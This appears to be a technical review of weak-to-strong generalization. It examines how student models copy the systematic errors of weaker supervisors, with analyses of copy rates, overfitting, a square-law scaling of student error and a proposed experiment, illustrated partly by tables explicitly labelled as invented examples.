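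Goel and colleagues found that students improved less when their errors were more similar to their supervisor's before training. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the raw correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, so similarity accounted for about 72% of the variation in improvement. After adjusting for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, and similarity accounted for about 12% of the remaining variation. Improvement here is measured from the student's own starting accuracy, which averaged 75.1% and rose by 7.4 points, rather than from the supervisor's accuracy.

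Similarity depended mostly on the task and varied little between pairs of models on the same task, so the correlation reflects differences between tasks more than differences between supervisors of one student. These findings are therefore weak evidence that stronger supervisors teach a student less because they resemble it more. Goel and colleagues also left out three weaker supervisors after some of their students got worse in training. If those supervisors made errors unlike their students', including them would have weakened the correlation, since dissimilar errors would have come with losses.

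Their results roughly indicate how many supervisor errors a student can predict. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right, students repeated about 44% of the supervisor's errors on their own training examples but only 28% on new questions. Students had apparently memorized some wrong labels without finding a pattern that applied to new questions. These supervisors averaged 79% accuracy, so even fairly strong supervisors make errors that a student can't predict. The published averages don't show whether the predictable share of errors rises with supervisor strength.

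Gorbett and colleagues tried to detect errors from models' internal activations. Given claims that two models had both accepted, their detector ranked them by how likely they were to be false. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 on datasets it had trained on but only 0.64 to 0.66 on others. A detector trained only to recognise true statements did better, scoring 0.90 on datasets it had trained on. A model that can tell true claims from false ones can spot a wrong label once it sees it, even if the error was a random flip. Detecting errors this way is therefore different from predicting them before seeing the label, as a student does when it learns a supervisor's pattern of errors.

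Measuring the overlap between supervisors' errors cannot replace testing the student. Li and Cai prove that a linear student's error can still take a range of values even when the overlap between every pair of supervisors' errors is known exactly.

### A near-chance supervisor that follows a rule

A very weak model may have learned only one crude cue, such as the length of the text. Another well-known cue, from the task that Zhong and colleagues used, is word overlap. A model can guess that one sentence follows from another because they share many words. If the cue is only slightly related to the correct answer, the supervisor's accuracy will be near chance, but its errors will be completely systematic.

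For example, suppose there are 1,000 sentence pairs, half with high word overlap and half with low. The correct answer is "yes" for 275 of the high-overlap pairs and "no" for 275 of the low-overlap pairs. A supervisor that answers "yes" whenever overlap is high and "no" whenever it is low gets 550 right. A second supervisor works out the correct answer but flips it at random 45% of the time, so it also averages 550.

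| | Flips at random | Follows word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55% | 55% |
| Errors that a second copy repeats | 45% | 100% |
| Similarity of two copies, corrected for accuracy | 0 | 1 |
| Best possible prediction of its labels | 55% | 100% |
| Errors that the student could predict | none | all |

The table assumes that a second copy of the random flipper would flip a new random set of labels, and that a second copy of the other supervisor would learn the same cue. With enough labels, a student could learn the task from the random flipper, but it would learn to count shared words from the other supervisor.

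Small models do sometimes behave like this. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models. After overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for particular answer letters, which came mainly from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. When Ali rotated the options, the errors followed the letter rather than the question.

Stronger models can have crude habits too. Kohli's nine judges were all wrong together on 5.1% of questions. If their errors were independent, this would happen on fewer than one question in 1,000. In about half of these cases they wrongly reported a contradiction, although "contradiction" was the correct answer to only 16.5% of questions. Gorbett and colleagues found that models tend to accept any claim put to them. On average, 30.2% of false claims were accepted by both models in a pair. Stricter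 thresholds for saying "yes" reduced this to 13.3%. Some of that drop is automatic, since a model that says "yes" less often accepts fewer false claims, but it shows how much shared error can come from a single bias.

*ADAGE* (2026) tests analogical reasoning with proverbs. On its Amharic questions, 14 models spread their errors almost evenly over three types of wrong answer (32.9%, 34.7% and 32.4%), which looks like guessing. Yet the models that failed a question tended to choose the same wrong answer, with a convergence above 0.50, compared with 0.33 for an even spread. This is only weak evidence of a shared pattern, because if ten models guess at random among three wrong answers, 49% of them will choose the most popular one on average. Among stronger models, errors clustered more clearly on wrong answers that closely resembled the right one, as the original hypothesis would predict.

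### The share of systematic errors and their number

Stronger supervisors make fewer errors overall, so even if a larger share of their errors are systematic, the number of systematic errors can rise or fall. It rises only if the share grows by a larger factor than the total shrinks. The next table shows two invented cases with the same supervisors.

| Supervisor accuracy (%) | Errors per 1,000 | Systematic if the share rises slowly | Systematic if the share rises quickly |
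|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 450 | 90 (20%) | 90 (20%) |
| 70 | 300 | 75 (25%) | 150 (50%) |
| 85 | 150 | 60 (40%) | 120 (80%) |

In both cases, the share of the supervisor's errors that are systematic rises as supervisors grow stronger, but it rises slowly in one and quickly in the other. When it rises slowly, a stronger supervisor always gives the student fewer systematic errors to learn. The number of systematic errors is highest for the mid-strength supervisor when the share rises quickly.

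Gorbett and colleagues use a formula that separates these effects for errors shared by two models. If both have an error rate of p and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of questions that both get wrong is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each model's error rate falls from 0.40 to 0.10 while the correlation between their errors rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the share of questions that both answer wrongly falls from 20.8% to 6.4%. However, when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong 64% of the time, up from 52%.

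They found a similar effect when they replaced models' written answers with linear classifiers that read the models' internal activations. The classifiers were more accurate, and the share of false claims that two of them both accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. The classifiers' errors were no less correlated than those in the written answers (0.28 compared with 0.25), so the share fell because the classifiers made fewer errors.

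Published results often give either the number of recurring errors or their share, but not both. Kim and colleagues' agreement rates describe a share, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic model of markets for expert services, uses separate curves for total error and the common share. It assumes that the share rises with capability but doesn't measure how fast. For BERT, the number of recurring errors and their share both fell.

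### Task difficulty and soft labels

Hard questions can make unrelated errors look related. Two models might each fail on 5% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones, with errors that are independent within each group. On a test with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, they would fail together on 10.3% of questions, compared with 6.3% if their errors were independent overall, which gives a correlation of 0.21. Both models may be guessing on the hard questions rather than sharing a misconception, and a student can't learn a pattern from guesses.

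Difficulty seems to explain only a small part of the measured similarity. Kohli grouped questions by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about them. This control accounted for 6.8% of the gap between the judges' joint accuracy and what independent judges would achieve, or 13.5% with finer groups. It may miss some of the effect of difficulty, because human disagreement is an imperfect guide to what models find hard. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest questions.

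A supervisor can be weak because it is a small model or because the questions are hard, and these two kinds of weakness may produce different errors. A small model and a capable model facing much harder questions could both score 55%. The small model might rely on a crude cue, while the capable one might reason its way to a different answer each time, as Hägele and colleagues' results on hard questions suggest. Experiments usually weaken a supervisor by making it smaller. People overseeing a superhuman system would be weak supervisors because the questions were hard, so their mix of random and systematic errors could differ from that of the small models in experiments.

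If retraining moves a supervisor's probability from 0.49 to 0.51, the hard label flips but the soft label barely changes. Near-chance supervisors are likely to give many probabilities close to 0.5, so their hard labels can make them look noisier than they are.

Hard labels can also discard useful information. Suppose the word-overlap supervisor has learned a little about the real task. For high-overlap pairs, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.57 when that is correct and 0.53 when it isn't. For low-overlap pairs, it gives 0.47 and 0.43. Its hard labels still follow word overlap exactly and are still 55% accurate, but its soft labels rank the pairs correctly within each group. A student that reproduced these probabilities and answered "yes" above 0.5 would still make all 450 errors. To do better, it would have to respond more strongly to the real task than to word overlap, for example because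 its pretrained features make the task more prominent. The language and chess labels of 2023 may therefore have differed in their mix of errors simply because the language labels were soft and the chess labels were hard.

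## Whether mid-strength supervisors make the errors that are hardest to correct

A student may copy more error from a mid-strength supervisor than from a much worse one.

1. Near-chance supervisors err unpredictably, so their errors average out over many labels.
2. Near-peer supervisors make few errors, so a student has little to copy.
3. Mid-strength supervisors still make many errors, and these are regular enough for the student to learn.
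4. A student therefore copies the most error from the middle of the range.

If the conclusion is right, improving a very poor supervisor could at first lead the student to copy more errors.

### Weak points in the argument

The first premise fails if a near-chance supervisor follows a crude rule such as counting shared words, because a student can learn every error that the rule produces. Even truly random errors average out only with enough labels. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) gives an exact formula for a student that fits a linear rule with d features to n labels from an imperfect supervisor:

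student's error = systematic error + random error × d/(n − d − 1)

Both terms on the right come from the supervisor's squared error. Adding labels shrinks the random part but not the systematic part. The table applies the formula to three invented supervisors and a student with 100 features.

| Supervisor | Systematic error | Random error | Student's error, 301 labels | 1,101 labels | 10,101 labels |
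|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.520 | 0.120 | 0.030 |
| Middling | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.250 | 0.130 | 0.103 |
| Strong | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.055 | 0.051 |

With 301 labels, the weak supervisor's student is the worst. The order changes at just under 1,000 labels, and with 10,101 labels, the middling supervisor's student is the worst by a wide margin.

A trained supervisor's errors aren't truly random, and a student with enough labels may learn all of them. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) trained language models on the predictions of weaker ones, using between 8 billion and 512 billion tokens of text. The students beat their teachers only when the data was limited. With enough data, their loss rose again until it matched the teacher's. A student that fully copies its supervisor makes all of the supervisor's errors, and the weakest supervisor has the most. Mid-strength supervisors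 can therefore pass on the most errors only at some dataset sizes, where there are enough labels to average out a weak supervisor's errors but too few for the student to learn them.

The second premise can fail because a near-peer supervisor is close to the student's ceiling, which may be far from perfect. In Guo and Yang's experiment on school mathematics, Mistral-7B was one point below its student's ceiling and still got 88% of the questions wrong. The student would have missed most of those questions even if trained on correct labels. A safer premise is that near-peer supervisors make few errors that the student could have avoided.

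The third premise has the least evidence. Larger BERT models repeated a smaller share of their errors when retrained, and studies have reached different conclusions about whether stronger models make more similar errors. The regularity of a supervisor's errors may also matter less than which errors the student already makes. *ErrOPD* (2026) studies on-policy distillation, in which a student writes its own answers and learns to match a teacher's probabilities for them. A Qwen3 student that already made a particular error in 0.11% of its samples reached at least half the teacher's rate of that error within 42 training steps. A student that started without the error didn't acquire it from the same teacher.

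That threshold probably doesn't carry over to ordinary finetuning, where the student trains on every wrong label, including errors it would never have made itself. But if students most readily pick up errors they already tend to make, the most persistent errors could come from supervisors close to the student in strength, whose weaknesses may resemble its own.

### Three meanings of "hardest to correct"

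A supervisor's errors could be called the hardest to correct if the student copies the largest share of them, if it copies the largest number of them, or if the student trained on them is the least accurate. In the invented example below, a different supervisor fits each definition.

| | Supervisor at 55% | Supervisor at 75% | Supervisor at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's errors (% of all items) | 45 | 25 | 10 |
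| Copy rate | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Copied errors (% of all items) | 9 | 15 | 8 |
| Share of correctly labelled items the student gets wrong | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Student accuracy (%) | 80.0 | 81.3 | 90.2 |

The student copies the most errors from mid-strength supervisors, although the share of supervisor errors it copies keeps rising with supervisor accuracy. As accuracy rises from 55% to 75%, that share triples while the supervisor's errors fall by less than half, so the student copies more errors in total. From 75% to 90%, the share rises by only a third while the supervisor's errors fall by 60%, so the total falls.

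The weakest supervisor's student is the least accurate because it also gets a fifth of the correctly labelled items wrong. Under the first premise, this student can't predict its supervisor's errors, so it is wrong equally often on correctly and incorrectly labelled items, and its 9% of "copied" errors are coincidences.

A supervisor above 85% accuracy makes errors on fewer than 15% of items, so even a student that copies all of them would copy fewer errors than it does from the 75% supervisor. It is less certain that the student also copies fewer errors from the weakest supervisors. If the copy rate at 55% accuracy were 0.34 instead of 0.2, the student would copy errors on 15.3% of all items, and total copied errors would no longer peak at mid-strength.

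If mid-strength supervisors produce less accurate students than weaker supervisors do, student accuracy should fall and then rise as supervisor accuracy increases. The published comparisons show no such dip, but they include hardly any supervisors with near-chance accuracy.

Choosing supervisors whose errors are easy to correct is risky. Li and Cai prove that weighting several supervisors to maximise the student's gain can give a far less accurate linear student than weighting them to minimise the student's error. The gain can be large simply because a supervisor makes many errors that the student filters out.

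### Agreement between students and supervisors

Burns and colleagues found that, after plain finetuning, students' agreement with their supervisors was often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy. This held for language tasks, chess and reward modeling, and across model sizes.

With W as the supervisor's accuracy, c as the copy rate and b as the share of correctly labelled items that the student gets wrong, agreement is W(1 − b) + (1 − W)c. It exceeds W only if

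(1 − W)c > Wb

so the student must repeat more errors than it adds. With a 60% supervisor, c must be more than 1.5 times b. With a 90% supervisor, it must be more than nine times b. If the student were equally likely to err on correctly and incorrectly labelled items, its agreement with any supervisor above 50% would fall below the supervisor's accuracy. Wherever agreement was higher, then, the errors of student and supervisor were related. If this includes the weakest supervisors, it counts against the first premise.

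Burns and colleagues were surprised that larger students copied the supervisor's answers less often, because those students had more capacity to imitate and the training objective rewarded imitation. The researchers found the same trend without early stopping, and when they measured the loss on the supervisor's labels instead of counting matching answers.

Testing the mid-strength hypothesis requires holding the student fixed and varying the supervisor. The agreement plots allow this, as the accuracy plots do, and one panel covers only the questions that the supervisor got wrong. In that panel, the higher a supervisor's line at a given student size, the more often the student copies that supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues discuss only the effect of student size in detail, but they summarise the plots as showing that agreement falls as the gap between student and supervisor grows.

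For a fixed student, a larger gap means a weaker supervisor. If their summary also holds for copied errors when the gap varies this way, the copy rate rises with supervisor strength and is highest near the ceiling, as in the invented example. That would count against the first meaning of the hypothesis. It wouldn't show where total copied errors peak, because that depends on how fast the copy rate rises compared with how fast the supervisor's errors fall.

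### Overfitting is worst at large gaps

In the reward modeling runs, students much stronger than their supervisors often got worse partway through training. If the supervisors' errors had averaged out, the students should have kept improving as they saw more labels. They trained for only one pass and never saw the same example twice, so memorising individual wrong labels can't easily explain the decline. The students more likely learned patterns in the errors that carried over to the test set.

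The gain from stopping training at the best point, chosen with correct labels, shows how much this overfitting hurts performance. The table compares this method with using weak labels to choose when to stop on the language tasks.

| Gaps and training method | PGR gained by stopping at the best point |
|---|---|
| All gaps, plain finetuning | 0.10 |
| Large gaps, plain finetuning | 0.15 |
| Large gaps, with the added confidence term | about 0.05 |

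Ideal stopping increased PGR more when the gap was large, and the difference is even greater in accuracy. A PGR gain of 0.15 on a 30-point gap is 4.5 points of accuracy, while a gain of 0.10 on a 10-point gap is one point. This suggests that, for a fixed student, learnable errors do the most harm under weak supervisors, which contradicts the hypothesis.

The result is still consistent with a low copy rate for the weakest supervisors. Suppose overfitting raises the copy rate by 0.1 everywhere. The student then copies an extra 4.5 points of errors from a supervisor at 55% accuracy and one extra point from a supervisor at 90%, because the weaker supervisor makes more errors. The comparison also sorts models by compute, and a large compute gap between supervisor and student can come from a large student as well as a weak supervisor. The supervisors at the widest gaps may still have been well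 above chance. Burns and colleagues add that their best accuracies may be slightly too high, because picking the highest of several noisy measurements favours those that are high by chance.

Later theoretical work also indicates that long training on weak labels is risky. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* recommends avoiding excessive training, based on its error bounds. Oh and colleagues prove that, with abundant labels, their small nonlinear student fits every correctly labelled example early in training, and that stopping at that point can produce weak-to-strong generalization. Neither result identifies the supervisor strength at which overfitting is most harmful.

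*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports overfitting in open models on mathematics problems. The table shows its results for plain finetuning on GSM8K. The supervisor and ceiling accuracies can be calculated from the published student accuracies and PGRs.

| Supervisor and student | Supervisor accuracy (%) | Student accuracy (%) | Strong ceiling (%) | Shortfall from ceiling (points) | PGR |
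|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B and 67B | 48.4 | 62.4 | 75.7 | 13.3 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3 8B and 70B | 74.8 | 75.2 | 80.4 | 5.2 | 0.07 |

The mid-strength DeepSeek supervisor's student ended further below its ceiling, but the near-peer Llama supervisor's student recovered a much smaller share of its performance gap (PGR). Which supervisor made the errors that were harder to correct again depends on whether we measure the remaining shortfall or the PGR. The comparison is only a hint, because the students differ and the Llama gap is small. With 1,319 test questions, the Llama PGR has a standard error of about 0.29 if the models' scores are independent.

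### Errors the student would have made anyway

On a yes-or-no task there is only one wrong answer, so a student that fails a question on its own looks the same as one that copied its supervisor's error. Larger students make fewer errors of their own, so their copy rate could fall with size even if they learned just as much from the supervisor's mistakes. Chess has less of this problem because two models that both miss a puzzle can choose different moves.

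The simplest correction subtracts the errors of the ceiling model. If a is its error rate on the items that the supervisor gets wrong, then

corrected copy rate = c − a

corrected copied errors = (1 − W)(c − a)

The next table applies this to the three supervisors from the earlier example, with an invented ceiling of 92%.

| Supervisor accuracy (%) | Copy rate | Ceiling model's error rate on the same items | Corrected copy rate | Corrected copied errors (% of all items) |
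|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 5.4 |
| 75 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 10.0 |
| 90 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 3.0 |

The ceiling model does worst on the 90% supervisor's errors because most of them are on hard questions. After the correction, the copy rate is highest for the mid-strength supervisor, whereas the raw copy rate rises steadily with supervisor strength. But this peak depends on how many of the supervisors' errors are on questions the ceiling model also gets wrong. If the ceiling model failed on only 0.20 of the 90% supervisor's errors, the corrected rate for that supervisor would be 0.60, the highest of the three.

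Subtraction can remove too little. In this example, the 55% supervisor's errors are unpredictable, so the remaining 5.4% comes from training on noisy labels, not from learning a pattern in the errors. Comparing the student with one trained on randomly flipped labels would remove that 5.4% too.

Subtracting the ceiling model's errors can also remove too much. The ceiling model and the student may fail the same question for different reasons, and subtraction counts that failure as the student's own even if the student learned it from the labels. Goel and colleagues instead counted only questions that the ceiling model gets right, and found an average copy rate of about 28%. They also noticed that students returned to their original answers more often on new questions than on training examples, so some of that 28% could be errors that the student made before any training. Checking the student's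 zero-shot answers to the same questions would identify them.

### The closest thing to a direct test

No published experiment appears to have measured a copy rate, corrected for shared errors, for the same student under three or more supervisors. Xue and colleagues came closest, with experiments that used up to 150 supervisors for one student, but they measured the student's total error without separating copied errors from the rest.

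Their theory does separate the two. The error the student copies is the overlap between what the supervisor's main features miss and what the student's can express. This overlap is usually smaller when the supervisor is more capable.

In the paper's simplest example, the correct answer is a normally distributed number with variance 1. The student has a feature that contains the answer exactly. The supervisor's feature mixes the answer with noise, and the answer accounts for a share η of that feature's variance. The supervisor's squared error is 1 − η. The student copies (1 − η)² of this error and corrects the remaining η(1 − η).

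| η | Supervisor's error | Copied | Corrected | Share copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 10% |

Here the weakest supervisor passes on the most error by either measure, and the amount of corrected error peaks in the middle, the reverse of the hypothesis. This happens because a supervisor with a faint signal predicts values close to the average, and its student learns to do the same, predicting only η times the correct value. On a yes-or-no question, where only the sign counts, that student would still answer correctly for any η above zero. The example therefore refutes the hypothesis as a general claim about squared error but offers little evidence about classification.

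In experiments by Xue and colleagues, a measure of the feature overlap correlated strongly with the student's error, while supervisor size predicted it less reliably. Some small supervisors produced better students than larger ones did, probably because of longer pretraining. Any test of the hypothesis should therefore order supervisors by measured accuracy rather than size. Xue and colleagues plotted student error against feature overlap, which wouldn't reveal a dip at intermediate supervisor accuracy. Their models would suit a direct test, though, if someone also compared the answers of supervisor, student and ceiling model question by question.

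The evidence so far suggests that near-peer supervisors have the highest raw copy rate and weak supervisors have the least accurate students. Total copied errors could still peak with mid-strength supervisors, but the overfitting results suggest that a peak with weak supervisors is at least as likely.

### An experiment that would decide

The experiment would use one pretrained student and about nine supervisors, with accuracies spaced evenly from 52% to just below a ceiling of around 90%. The tasks should include yes-or-no questions and at least one task with many possible wrong answers, such as chess. Experimenters should weaken some supervisors by using smaller models and others by giving them fewer training examples, because the two methods may produce different errors at the same accuracy.

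Each supervisor would need two students, one trained on the supervisor's hard labels and the other on the random-flip control. The difference between the students' error rates on the questions the supervisor gets wrong, multiplied by the supervisor's error rate, gives the share of all questions on which pattern copying caused an error.

The experimenters should repeat the comparison with, say, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 labels, because a peak may appear only at some dataset sizes. They should save checkpoints throughout training and apply the same stopping rule to every student. They should also retrain each supervisor several times, since a single copy may have unusual errors. With five repeats, the experiment needs 270 students per task, plus the ceiling models. Goel and colleagues did 180 training runs, so a version with small open models is feasible.

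With 5,000 test questions, the difference in pattern-copied errors between two supervisors would have a standard error of roughly 0.9 percentage points, assuming that each error rate in the comparison is near 10% of all items and that the scores are independent. Using the same questions for both supervisors should reduce the standard error. If pattern-copied errors were three points higher for mid-strength supervisors than for both the weakest and the strongest, the difference would be easy to detect.

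The hypothesis about total copied errors would be supported if that peak appeared on most tasks and persisted after retraining. It would fail if pattern-copied errors fell steadily as supervisors got stronger, which would happen if near-chance supervisors mostly followed crude rules. Even a clear peak would matter to a developer only if student accuracy dipped at the same point, because otherwise the stronger supervisor would still produce the better student.

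## How the student's error scales with the supervisor's error

In simple models, theorists can calculate the student's error under any supervisor, from one that has learned almost nothing to one nearly as capable as the student. The best-known result is a square law, in which a supervisor with squared error L produces a student with squared error of about L².

### Where the square comes from

Medvedev and colleagues proved versions of this law for random feature networks, where a model's strength is its width. The fixed first-layer units of the supervisor and student are drawn from the same distribution, but the student has many more. The supervisor trains on unlimited correct labels, so its only source of error is having too few units. The student's trainable weights start at zero, and it trains on unlimited labels from the supervisor. Errors are scaled so that a model that always predicts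 zero has an error of 1.

Since the supervisor has reached the lowest error its units allow, scaling all its predictions up or down can't improve them. A supervisor with error L therefore predicts 1 − L times the correct answer, plus noise uncorrelated with that answer. The shortfall contributes L² to its error and the noise contributes L(1 − L), which add up to L. For example, if the supervisor's error is 0.2, the shortfall accounts for 0.04 of it and the noise for 0.16. A student that learns the scaled-down answer and none of the noise has an error of exactly L², which is 0.04 in this example.

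For a class of linear networks, Medvedev and colleagues prove that the student's error is at most about L², where L is the supervisor's error, ignoring constants and logarithms. For ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs, they prove that the ratio of student error to supervisor error shrinks to zero as the supervisor gets wider. If they also assume that the features behave as though they were normally distributed (Gaussian universality), they can prove that the ReLU student's error shrinks at least as fast as L^1.49. In simulations, the fitted exponents were 2.03 for linear networks and 1.85 for ReLU networks.

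They also prove that no student in this setting can do much better than the square:

student's error ≥ (√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² / 4 ≥ ¾L²

The proof treats predictions as points. Wherever training stops, shrinking the student's predictions towards zero can't bring them closer to the weak labels, so they must lie within a sphere whose diameter runs from zero to the weak labels. The sphere has radius √(1 − L)/2, and the correct answer lies outside it, √(1 + 3L)/2 from its centre. The closest the student can get to the correct answer is the difference between these lengths, (√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))/2.

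A student's error could be as low as 0.009 if its supervisor's error is 0.1, but no lower than about 0.90 if its supervisor's error is 0.99. In a chain of students, each trained on the previous one's labels, every student's error is still at least (1 − √(1 − L))², where L is the first supervisor's error. This bound is 0.086 when L is 0.5.

### Stopping before the student copies the noise

The student can separate the correct answer from the noise because it learns some patterns faster than others. After training for time t, it has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of a given pattern in the supervisor's predictions, where λ is larger for patterns that vary more in the student's features. Suppose λ is 1 for the correct answer and 0.001 for the noise. At t = 10, the student has learned 99.995% of the correct answer and 1% of the noise. By t = 10,000, it has learned at least 99.995% of both and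 is almost a copy of its supervisor.

Oliveira and Paquette calculate the student's error at every stopping time. Their inputs have d dimensions, the supervisor has d^α units, and the correct answer has degree k, which is roughly like the degree of a polynomial. The student learns low-degree patterns first. The table applies their formulas to a supervisor with α = 5 and a correct answer of degree 2. The supervisor's error L is then about d^(−3), or 0.001 if d is 10. The figures ignore constants and logarithms, so they show only the scale.

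| Highest degree learned before stopping | Training time | Student's error | Relation to L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d² | about 1 | Student hasn't learned the answer |
| 2 | d³ | 0.000001 | L² |
| 4 | d⁵ | 0.00001 | L^(5/3) |
| 6 | d⁷ | 0.001 | L |

The square law holds when training stops between degree k and degree (α + k)/2. A wider supervisor has a larger α, so this window is longer. A wider supervisor's errors also lie in higher-degree patterns, which the student learns later. The theory therefore predicts that students copy a poor supervisor's mistakes sooner, and that the stopping point matters less when the supervisor is nearly as strong as the student. This agrees with the 2023 experiments, where overfitting did the most harm when the student was much stronger than its supervisor.

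If α is at most k, the supervisor is too narrow to learn the answer, so both models' errors stay close to 1 no matter when training stops.

The law can be weaker when the correct answer combines several degrees. Suppose the answer is almost entirely degree 2, with a tiny degree-4 part. With α = 5, the supervisor can learn both parts. The student must train long enough to learn the degree-4 part, but by then it has started to copy the supervisor's degree-4 errors. For the mixture that Oliveira and Paquette analyse, the student's error is at best about L^(5/3).

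With α = 3, the supervisor can't learn any of the degree-four part. If that part's share of the answer is proportional to 1/d, both models' errors shrink in proportion to 1/d. The student then improves on its supervisor by at most a constant factor, because it can remove noise but can't recover something the supervisor never represented. These results assume Gaussian universality and an infinitely wide student, though the formulas match simulations closely.

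### The largest gain and the highest PGR

Suppose the supervisor's error is L, the student's error is exactly L², and the student's ceiling error is zero. The absolute gain, or reduction in error, is L − L², and PGR is (L − L²)/L = 1 − L.

| Supervisor's error | Student's error | Absolute gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
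| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

The mid-strength supervisor, with an error of 0.5, gives the largest gain, while PGR keeps rising as the supervisor approaches the ceiling. When the supervisor's error L falls slightly, the student's error falls by 2L times as much. The gain therefore grows until L falls to 0.5, then shrinks because the supervisor improves faster than the student. The near-peer supervisor still produces the best student, so a developer would have no reason to prefer the supervisor with the largest gain.

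The exact exponent makes little difference to this pattern. If the student's error is L^1.49, the gain peaks at a supervisor error of 0.44, and PGR still rises towards 1 as the supervisor's error falls. The pattern changes if the student's error is a constant fraction of its supervisor's. At 80%, for example, PGR stays at 0.20 and the worst supervisor gives the largest gain.

Accuracy on yes-or-no questions scales differently from error because it depends only on the sign of each prediction. If the correct answers are +1 and −1 and the supervisor's noise is normally distributed, supervisors with errors L of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 are 63%, 84% and 99.9% accurate. A student that removes all the noise predicts 1 − L times the correct answer, so its sign is always right and its accuracy is 100% with all three supervisors.

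This student's accuracy is the same with any supervisor, and its PGR is always 1. Its accuracy gain over the supervisor is therefore largest when the supervisor is weakest.

### Bounds based on disagreement

The band that Yao and colleagues (2025) proved for classification requires no assumption about network width. If D is the disagreement between student and supervisor and C is a constant, the student's error lies between

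supervisor's error − C√D and supervisor's error + C√D

The lower end limits the gain to C√D. Training on weak labels is meant to reduce D, so a student that fits its labels more closely has less room to improve on them. The upper end allows the student to be worse than its supervisor, so disagreement alone doesn't guarantee a gain.

The range is hard to use when the supervisor's error is close to zero. If C is 1 and D is 0.01, a supervisor error of 0.50 puts the student's error between 0.40 and 0.60. With a supervisor error of 0.05, the same disagreement allows any student error from 0 to 0.15, so the student could be perfect or have three times the supervisor's error. D would have to fall to about 0.0001 to narrow the range to 0.04–0.06.

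The bound on calibration has the same weakness. It allows the student's calibration error to differ from its supervisor's by up to 2√(1 − e^(−D)), on a scale from 0 to 2. For a yes-or-no task with D = 0.01, this is 0.10 on the usual scale, about twice the smallest Pythia supervisor's calibration error of 0.049.

Charikar and colleagues showed for convex sets that the student's gain over its supervisor is at least as large as the disagreement between them. Yao and colleagues also extend this result from squared error to a divergence between output distributions. In experiments on synthetic tasks, the gain was close to the disagreement. If the student's error is exactly the square of the supervisor's error L, the gain and the disagreement both equal L(1 − L), because the student differs from its supervisor only by the noise it has removed.

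*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) drops the convexity requirement. It finds that a gain is more likely when the student comes close to the supervisor's posterior mean, roughly the average prediction of all the supervisors that could have led to that student. For squared error, it gives a condition under which making the student larger ensures this. Neither theory predicts the disagreement from the supervisor's accuracy, so neither gives a complete curve of student error against supervisor error.

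### Near-peers with the student's features

In the square-law model, the supervisor approaches the student by getting wider. A supervisor can also become a near-peer through features that resemble the student's, more correct labels, or better-tuned training, and these routes lead to different predictions.

In the theory of Dong and colleagues, PGR depends on feature overlap. When label noise causes nearly all the supervisor's error and weak labels are plentiful, PGR is at least about

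1 − d_o/d_w

where, as before, d_w counts the dimensions of the supervisor's features and d_o their overlap with the student's. With d_w = 200, this minimum is 0.95 for an overlap of 10 and 0.55 for an overlap of 90. If the student has the same features as the supervisor, the minimum is zero, because the student inherits all the noise. A near-peer of this kind leaves the student little to correct, whereas the square law predicts a PGR near 1.

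Giving the supervisor more correct labels reduces the noise in both models by the same factor, so the minimum PGR hardly changes at first. Eventually, the errors caused by the features' limits dominate. Suppose the overlap is 50, the student's features occupy 100 dimensions, the student has 10,000 weak labels, and the errors from the features' limits are 1% of the label noise for the supervisor and 0.5% for the student. The minimum PGR is 0.72 when the supervisor has 401 correct labels, but about −0.02 when it has 10,201. The true PGR can be higher than this minimum, but Dong and colleagues also saw PGR fall with more correct labels in some synthetic experiments.

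One test of the theory used real images and paired the same student, the image model CLIP-B32, with each of five supervisors from the ResNet family. The models predicted people's ages from photographs of their faces, and only a linear layer was trained on top of each model. PGR was closely related to how much the models' features overlapped and how many dimensions those features occupied. This supports the theory's emphasis on features, but only for a regression task with frozen models.

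Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, study supervisors trained on a limited number n of correct labels with a penalty on large weights. If the supervisor's width and penalty are both optimal, no student trained only on the supervisor's labels can have an error that shrinks at a faster rate than the supervisor's as n grows. Medvedev and colleagues' supervisor is optimal only among supervisors of the same width, which is why a wider student can still beat it by a growing factor.

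A student can improve much more on a badly tuned supervisor. In one case covered by the theory, an optimal supervisor's error shrinks as n^(−2/3), while that of a supervisor with too small a penalty shrinks only as n^(−0.2). A well-tuned student of the second supervisor still achieves the n^(−2/3) rate. Ignoring constants, with n = 10,000 labels the supervisor's error is 0.16 and the student's is 0.002. The student's error can be well below the square of the supervisor's here because the lower limit assumes an optimally trained supervisor. As the supervisor's tuning improves, the student's rate stays the same and its advantage disappears.

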